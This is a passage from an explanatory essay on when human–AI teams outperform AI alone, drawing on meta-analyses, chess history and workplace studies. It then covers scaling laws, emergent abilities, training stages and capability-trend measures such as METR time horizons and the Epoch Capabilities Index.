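| The same, where the AI was stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of g = 0.64 means that the average team did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But on average the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, so most of the improvement was augmentation without complementarity.

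The last two rows of the table fit the idea that human–AI partnership is temporary. Teams did better than either people or AI alone when the people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show this especially clearly because they used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and teams 69 per cent, so the AI alone did best. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and teams 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

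### Corrections and spoiled answers

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out conditions for a successful team, which depend on whether each member can correct the other's mistakes. When a person has the final say, the team beats the AI alone only if the person corrects the AI's wrong answers more often than they overrule its right ones.

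This gets harder as the AI improves, even if the person's skill stays the same. Suppose a person corrects half of the AI's mistakes and spoils a tenth of its right answers. In 100 cases, the results would be:

| AI alone, right answers | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 7 | 78 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88 |

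Once the AI is right about 83 per cent of the time, it does better alone than in a human–AI team. The team's results keep improving after that point, so a manager who tracked only those results would not notice that the AI had overtaken the team.

People may also behave differently as the AI improves. Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical cases and found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI can discourage people from correcting it. If people correct fewer of the AI's mistakes but still change as many of its right answers to wrong ones, the partnership stops being the best option sooner than in the table.

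### Different tasks at one time

The 2024 meta-analysis compares tasks in which the AI was weaker with other tasks in which it was stronger, but doesn't follow any one task as AI improves. The comparison can show how a team's performance would change as AI improves only if the tasks are similar in other ways. Detecting fake reviews and identifying birds may differ in many ways besides how well people do them, and some of those differences could explain why one team succeeded and the other failed.

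The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the variation in how teams compared with their better member was not due to sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to any particular job.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The losses may therefore come from the advice-giving arrangement, and people could avoid them by organising the work differently. Teams did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at choosing between set options. Their average g in creative tasks was 0.19, though with only 34 effect sizes the true figure could be zero.

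The experiments also predate today's systems, since the search for them ended seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the results. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

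This newer analysis has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of person and AI (g = −0.35). The two analyses don't establish that teams are falling further behind, as they should if progress in AI were bringing partnerships to an end. The newer figure is lower than the earlier −0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, the tasks are different, and removing outlying experiments changes the newer figure to −0.20.

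Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes (9 per cent) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Kulveit and Hadshar's criterion for the end of the cyborg period depends on this measurement, which most researchers do not make.

### One AI, two kinds of team

A human–AI team can succeed or fail with the same AI, depending on how people use it. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants ran a simulated shop. In each period they decided how much stock to order, earned money on every sale and paid to store unsold stock. The researchers converted profits to a common scale on which higher is better.

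| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| A language model advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| A person advised by the algorithm and the language model | 0.534 |
| The language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw the language model's advice and reasons before making each decision scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the two baselines. When people only gave the model occasional guidance, the team did no better than the model alone. Whether this work appears to be still in the period of partnership can therefore depend on which arrangement is tested.

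Participants in the human baseline condition already had the algorithm's advice, so they were not working unaided. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many firms work this way. The experiment therefore measured what a language model adds for people who already have a tool, which is probably the more useful question for those firms.

Teams could have a higher average score even if no individual beat both the AI and their own unaided play, because weak players might have copied the AI while strong players ignored it. Each participant played each game in only one condition, so Baek and colleagues could not check this person by person and compared the distributions of scores instead. For example, if 80 per cent of people would score 50 or less at the better of their own level and the AI's, but only 20 per cent of team scores are that low, at least 60 per cent of people must have gained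 from working with the AI. By this method, the minimum share of participants who gained was between 30 and 60 per cent, depending on the game. However, the average individual gain was clearly above zero in only one of the three games.

People helped partly by noticing when something had gone wrong. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way. The language model did not always detect this, and people stepped in to order more. This advantage might not last, since a better model could learn to detect lost orders too.

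### When people improve

Most phase models describe machines that improve while people stay the same. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that improvement in people can also change how useful a human–AI partnership is. They asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by an AI model. A second AI model, built for fact-checking, was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote among them.

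The AI was much better overall, but people did better on the sentences where it was least confident. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people's majority verdict. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

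This result is consistent with the meta-analysis, in which teams usually lost when the AI was stronger, if we treat the 280 difficult sentences as a separate task. People were the stronger partner on those sentences. So people can remain useful in a small part of a job long after AI has overtaken them in the job as a whole. If a firm kept sending people only the cases in which they did better, the share of those cases would shrink as the AI improved, and that decline could serve as a warning.

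Jain and colleagues then gave people AI help with the difficult sentences. Showing them search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's verdict, raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent. By a later round, people had improved with practice. Individuals working alone were right 82.7 per cent of the time on the full set, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

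Dividing the sentences between people and AI still worked in the later round, with an overall accuracy of 90.3 per cent. So one form of partnership had stopped being useful while another remained useful, because the people had improved rather than the AI.

Practice might also make people better partners for AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition, though it is hard to learn when to trust an AI without it.

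With feedback, the estimated g for human–AI teams relative to the better of the person or AI alone was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers: 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. The 0.30 estimate is also based on only 24 effect sizes.

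Still, the finding is some evidence that people can learn to use AI better, which would delay automation in Amin and colleagues' model. But learning does not always lead to complementarity. In three studies with detailed records, participants learned to follow the better-performing AI when they had useful signals about it. Following a better adviser brings a team's results closer to the adviser's, but following alone can't make the team's results better than the adviser's.

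### Software developers

These experiments mostly use short tasks and people who are new to them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead studied experienced programmers doing their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether developers could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

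The developers took 19 per cent longer on these tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. User surveys are therefore a poor way to tell when people have begun to work better with AI than without it.

The result applies to tools from the first half of 2025. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported that the data were unreliable because more developers were declining to take part, not wanting to work without AI. They were probably the developers who gained most from AI, so the experiment likely underestimated its benefit.

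Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, although the data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. An automated summary of the forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts METR's overall estimate at a 6 per cent speed-up. The post itself reaches 20 per cent by deliberately choosing assumptions that favour a large effect. Both figures are uncertain, but either would reverse the slowdown METR found earlier.

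The developers' refusal to work without AI resembles Licklider's symbiosis, but it is weak evidence that the partnership was productive, since the developers in the first trial also believed in a benefit they were not getting. The refusal also creates a lasting measurement problem. If almost nobody in a trade will work without AI, researchers cannot find out how well people there do alone, so they cannot make the comparison that defines the phase.

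Neither trial tested AI working alone, so they can show whether AI helped developers but not whether the developers still added anything.

### Chess from 1997 to 2005

Unlike the experiments, chess provides a single task that people, machines and teams have performed for decades. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In June 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, which let both players consult a computer during the game.

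The match finished 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are a very small sample, but the closer result is what we would expect if computers helped the weaker player more. No computer played alone, so the match could not show whether a human–computer team was better than a computer.

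A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess came closer to doing so. In this "freestyle" event, people could use any computer help they liked, and machines could enter too. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who ran three computers at once and finished ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. Hydra, a machine built for chess, failed to reach the quarter-finals. Later that month, Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's strongest players, by 5½ points to ½.

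In the summer of 2005, the best teams seem to have been better than a machine that was far better than a leading grandmaster. This differs from the average result in the meta-analysis, where teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. Kasparov attributed the amateurs' success to their skill in directing the computers. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, the person in such a team mainly decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed, which may not require playing chess better than a machine.

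### Do people still add anything to a chess engine?

Chess programs, or engines, have improved greatly since then. By the mid-2020s the leading engine, Stockfish, had a rating of about 3,600 on lists that compare engines with each other. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, reached in 2014. If the two scales matched, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score less than 2 per cent of the points against Stockfish. The scales don't match exactly, but engines are clearly far stronger than people.

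That alone does not make people useless as partners, since Hydra was already far stronger than Adams in 2005. Teams were still doing well in 2014, when they won 53 games in a freestyle tournament and engines won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's article in *Wired* that year. These totals do not include how many games each side played, so they are weak evidence that teams were better.

Marginal Revolution states that engines have for years been too strong for human–AI teams to make sense, but cites no tournament results. It also describes how a program took over the person's old job of choosing between programs. Researchers at Google DeepMind combined up to ten versions of their program AlphaZero, each with a different style, and let the system switch between them. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone, so choosing between programs had become valuable again.

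A team need never do worse than its engine, because the person can always play the engine's move, but in practice teams sometimes do worse. The people in Cabrera and colleagues' hotel-review task would have scored 73 per cent instead of 69 if they had accepted every answer from the AI. They did worse because they thought they could improve on its answers. A person who always plays the engine's move avoids making the team worse, but also adds nothing to it.

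A small human contribution is most likely to survive in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows its players to use engines, and people still compete for its world title. By the early 2020s, the great majority of games in the championship final were draws. The few wins might reflect human judgement, faster computers, longer analysis or an opponent's clerical error. Because human–engine teams play each other, the results do not show how well an engine would do alone with the same computer and time.

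A fair test would also have to account for cost. If a player's judgement improves an engine's results slightly, but a second computer would improve them more for less money, nobody has a practical reason to pay for the player's help. Kulveit and Hadshar's AI period would cover this case, but they gave no figure for a "negligible" human contribution, so people who agree about what happened in every game could still disagree about whether the partnership is over.

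The draws suggest another reason for caution. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, and once an engine almost never loses, no partner can do much to improve its results. The human contribution may have disappeared because there was hardly any room to improve. Few jobs have such a ceiling. A medical researcher who already has excellent AI could still gain a great deal from a slightly better idea, so human–AI teams might last longer in research than in chess, even if AI became equally dominant in research.

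### From an order to a date

In chess, human–computer teams were still beating machines eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In the hotel-review task, the AI already did better alone than with a human partner when Cabrera and colleagues tested it. Human–AI teams may once have been best at detecting fake reviews, or AI may have gone straight from being useless to being better alone. A single experiment cannot show which happened or how long it took.

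To estimate when human–AI teams would stop outperforming AI alone, researchers would have to repeat the same task with each new generation of AI, using people of similar skill and testing people, AI and teams each time. If the teams' lead over AI shrank steadily, researchers could project when it would reach zero. Ordinary publication is too slow for this. The 2024 meta-analysis appeared sixteen months after its newest experiments, and AI developers had released several generations of models by then.

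Even repeated tests would show only when one way of working together stopped being best. If the students in the inventory experiment had started by giving the language model occasional guidance, they would have had little reason to continue. If they had then switched to making each decision themselves with the model's advice, partnership would have become best without any change in the AI. Partnership is therefore most likely to come before automation, and not after it, where the task, the people's skill and the way they use the AI all stay the same, but employers have good reasons to change all three.

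## Training experiments on sudden gains in ability

Researchers can control a model's training far more strictly than employers can control how people work with AI. They can retrain a network on the same data from a new random starting point and check whether it goes through the same stages, much as embryologists can compare the development of many frog embryos. They can also train models of many sizes and check whether a skill appears at a predictable size.

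### What researchers can predict before training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 nats (units of natural logarithm), and one that always gave it one half would have 0.69. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

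A scaling law is an equation that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation (compute) that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in each of these, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers still mostly use the form that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022:

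L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate E and the other constants from small runs.

Suppose a company trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and their losses are 4.00, 3.60 and 3.28. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80 per cent as much. If loss follows a power law in compute, this ratio stays the same, so the next two increases should lower the loss by about 0.26 and 0.20. The company can therefore predict a loss of 2.82 for a model with 100 times the compute of its largest run, before paying to train it.

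Small errors grow in such forecasts. If the company had measured the third loss as 3.30, the ratio would have been 75 per cent and the forecast 2.91, so an error of 0.02 would have grown to 0.09. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ran into this problem when they fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of 268 million. They also found that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. They could see no reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

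The best-known scaling laws have also disagreed. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed Kaplan's advice trained their models on too little text. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that no one has settled why loss follows a power law. Scaling laws are what Popper called trends, though they are unusually well measured.

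### From loss to skills

A company that correctly predicted a loss of 2.82 still would not know whether its model could add, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and only a tiny share of tokens may depend on a particular skill. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped.

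Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. Two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. One found steady improvement, while the other, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other details, found that scores rose and fell.

Skills are related to loss, however. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. Loss therefore works somewhat like a developmental age. It can show that two models are at the same point in development, but not what they can do at that point. Yudkowsky and Soares raised this problem about perplexity, another way of expressing loss.

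### Emergent abilities and the scoring objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In its examples, performance stayed close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. GPT-3 could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much compute to make the same jump.

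Better data or methods can lower the threshold for an ability, sometimes by a great deal, and Wei and colleagues did not claim that it is fixed. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers when it had to answer directly. But training LaMDA models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit sums at only 40 million parameters.

The failure of one large model is also weak evidence that a larger one will fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected its design was at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about eight times the compute, without any of the major design changes they had suggested.

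Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The chance of passing is then p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole task right |
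|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model's skill at a single step rises by 15 points with each row, but most of the gain in the final score comes in the last row. The first model would probably score zero on a 100-question test, so the improvement from the first model to the second would be easy to miss.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. The sudden improvement became gradual when they gave partial credit by counting wrong digits. With all-or-nothing scoring but many more questions, they found that even the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full marks if the model's most probable choice was correct and none otherwise.

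If the scoring objection is right, forecasters could predict some sudden gains by tracking success on single steps. Someone who had measured rates of 50, 65 and 80 per cent could have expected 95 per cent next, and therefore a jump from 11 to 60 per cent in the rate of getting all ten steps right. The jump still matters to users, because a firm that needs all ten steps done correctly can't use a model that usually gets eight right.

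Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that as models grew, they gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities even while their scores stayed near chance. This hidden progress did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also pointed out that scores jumped on tasks that only require choosing one answer, where errors cannot build up over many steps.

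### What later work reopened

The models in this dispute are now obsolete, and later experiments have changed the explanation for sudden gains. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear when loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even when answers are scored by degree rather than as right or wrong. The scoring method therefore does not explain every sudden gain.

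Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance can also produce a jump. They trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set their starting parameters and the order of their data. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, because some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and the rest had not.

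As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump at a size that depended partly on luck. Most published scaling curves use one run per size, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, almost none of the copies learned to produce valid answers. At 10 per cent some did, and above 20 per cent all did. The copies at 10 per cent still fell into two distinct groups when the researchers measured loss instead of right answers, so the split was not due to scoring alone. The skill was modest, though, and consisted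 mainly of recovering the format of a multiple-choice answer.

These results partly support both sides of the original dispute. Some jumps come from how models are scored, while others are real changes in what a particular model has learned. But even when a jump is real, the probability that a model learns the ability may have been rising for some time. Rare successes among smaller models could then serve as a warning, if anyone could afford enough training runs to find them.

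### Stages inside one training run

Researchers can also save copies of a single model as it trains and examine how it changes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) did this for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. For instance, if "Lovelace" came after "Ada" earlier in a document, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada".

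Olsson and colleagues measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well it uses what came before. In models of different sizes with at least two layers, this advantage rose abruptly early in training, as induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form these heads, showed no such rise. When the researchers changed the models' design to make the heads easier to form, the rise came earlier.

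Some stages occur in a particular order because of how their parts fit together. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, first published in 2024, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues divided the training of a two-layer language model into five stages. They placed a boundary wherever the local learning coefficient levelled off. This coefficient is a measure of complexity based on how readily the loss rises when the parameters change slightly.

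The model first learned which tokens often follow one another, then longer common phrases. It next formed heads that carry information from the previous token, and then induction heads, which use that information. This is a strong kind of order because the later step depends on the earlier one, as the steamboat depended on the steam engine. However, the last stage brought no obvious change in behaviour, and the researchers identified the boundaries from the complete curve after training. The measure makes the start of a stage easier to recognise than most stage schemes do, but this experiment did not show that it could forecast the next stage.

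*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) later mapped how the parts of a small model respond to different tokens as it trains. The maps showed the induction circuit forming, along with an unexpected structure that counts spaces, so even a careful list of stages may leave some out.

A longer delay occurs in grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network trained on modular division, which is division in clock-like arithmetic. The network learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to do equally well on new ones. Someone watching only its scores on new examples would have seen them stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly.

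*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found gradual progress behind a similar jump. The researchers analysed a network that had learned modular addition and found that it treated numbers as rotations around a circle. They then measured how much of this method was present in copies saved earlier in training. The method had been developing long before performance on new examples rose, and the sharp rise came as the network removed what it had memorised. But the researchers could construct this warning sign only after they understood the finished network.

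*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer case of advance warning. In BERT, an earlier kind of language model, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words. The model then did better on grammar tests. When the researchers prevented these links from forming, the model's grammar got worse. The signal therefore came before the new ability and contributed to it, as the fourth test requires.

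### Do the stages recur?

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest direct check, compares 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs developed very similarly despite their different random seeds, with a few outliers.

Particular skills can develop less regularly. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 copies of a six-layer network to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "The dog that can swim has eaten" into "Has the dog that can swim eaten?", while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can the dog that swim has eaten?" All the copies passed through the same early stages, and most learned the correct rule, but some learned the simpler one from the same data.

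The amount of training data also matters. In the grokking experiments, networks with less data took much longer to learn the general rule, and with enough data the delay between memorising and generalising could disappear. A stage that looks natural in one experiment may therefore be missing from another.

### Forecasting a jump before it happens

Forecasts work best after a model has begun to show a skill. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, related accuracy, Q, directly to training compute, C:

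−log Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q so that guessing scored zero. They used smaller runs to predict scores on 12 tests for models with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. But they fitted the equation only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. They also did not vary the model design, the data mixture or the ratio of data to parameters, which helps explain why they found more regularity than Lourie, Hu and Cho did.

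Predicting the first success is harder, because scores at chance level show no trend to extrapolate. One way around this is to measure successes too rare for an ordinary test to detect. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu and colleagues let small models attempt each problem a huge number of times, until one attempt succeeded. They could then extrapolate from the very small success rates they measured.

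Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, instead gave weak models extra training on the task itself, called finetuning. A finetuned model begins to succeed at a higher loss, meaning earlier in its development, than a model that sees only a few examples in its instructions. More finetuning data moves this point earlier still. Snell and colleagues measured this effect with different amounts of data, fitted a curve to it, and extended the curve back to almost no finetuning data to predict the loss at which a model without finetuning would begin to succeed.

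The researchers made these predictions from models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the correct loss. They then removed their most advanced small models to see how far ahead the method still worked. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so we can convert this distance into time.

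| Task | How far ahead, in compute | Notice at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| School mathematics problems | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 6 months |

Several months' notice would be valuable, but these figures probably overstate how much notice the forecasts give. Snell and colleagues counted any prediction within 0.1 nats as a success, which can be a large error. They calculated that reducing the loss of Meta's LLaMA 2 models by just 0.15 nats would require increasing their size from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. On the mathematics problems, one forecast also missed the 0.1 nat target, although the forecasts on either side of it met it.

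Larger models were already known to have learned all four tasks, so the experiment could not show how often the method predicts a jump that never comes. Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the answer. They predicted that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large, and its later models used different data, so the forecast remains unchecked.

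For comparison, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would give about five years' notice, but the smaller models could already solve some of the problems. Forecasters also need to name the skill and collect examples of it before they can finetune a model. They may get no warning of an ability that nobody has thought to test, just as Engelbart's thinker could not foresee long division.

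### One training run and the whole field

Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), distinguish predicting how a single system will perform from predicting where the field is heading. Repeatable stages in training are evidence about single systems. Every ordinary language model starts with random parameters and has to form its own induction heads. Because a model trained in 2026 goes through the same stage as one trained in 2020, the stage shows how far a training run has progressed but not which period AI is in.

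Biologists make the same distinction between how an organism develops and how species evolve. They can't predict which species will evolve from frogs by studying the stages of a frog egg. A training run is like the egg's development, but the history of AI is more like evolution, because developers keep changing the design, the data and the goal of training between models. Genewein and colleagues attribute growth in effective computing power to better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, none of which develops during a training run.

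The experiments do support the narrower prediction that each new model should learn a simpler ability before any ability that depends on it, as long as companies keep training similar networks on similar text. But we can infer little about Licklider's sequence from this, because nobody has shown that a machine's ability to work alone depends on its ability to work in partnership with people.

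## Capability trends and what counts as a break in them

Judging whether the whole field has entered a new period requires a measure that can compare models from different years and companies. A single test rarely lasts long enough, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones get almost everything right. The two measures that now cover several years of progress are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Growth in both sped up in about 2024, which might reflect the start of a phase, a temporary burst or a fault in the measures.

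### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so a model might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

METR's tasks mostly involve software and research engineering. People attempt many of them first, and METR takes the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

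p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the horizon, or the task length at which the chance is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 320 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of 80-minute tasks, half of 320-minute tasks and 20 per cent of 21-hour tasks.

In this example the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one, which is about the ratio Margondai and colleagues report. The gap can be wider. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success but only 70 minutes for 80 per cent.

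Most stage schemes lack a recognisable start for each phase, and a time horizon could provide one. For instance, the period of agents could begin when a model's horizon passes 24 hours of human work. This definition would also need a success rate. If the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one, choosing the 80 per cent standard delays the start by two doublings, which is between six and thirteen months at the rates METR has measured.

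The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for failed attempts and differences between people. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis. This makes sense, because if every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and growth would look slower than it was.

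### How Epoch builds its index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, C, the benchmark's difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. Models with capabilities of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 would score 18, 50, 82 and 95 per cent. Capability rises by 0.5 each time, but the scores rise by 32, 32 and 13 points.

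Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They could still compare models that had no tests in common. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's scores show how much harder the hard test is, which puts the other two models on the same scale. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the scores.

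Epoch AI's current index draws on 41 benchmarks and normally requires at least four scores for each model. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but these numbers are arbitrary, and only differences between models are meaningful. When the index began, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Older models' scores can shift slightly when new results arrive, because Epoch recalculates all scores together.

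Ho and colleagues reduce each model to one number in their index, although models are better at some tasks than others. They found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Even so, the index predicted most benchmark scores fairly well.

### The change of pace since 2024

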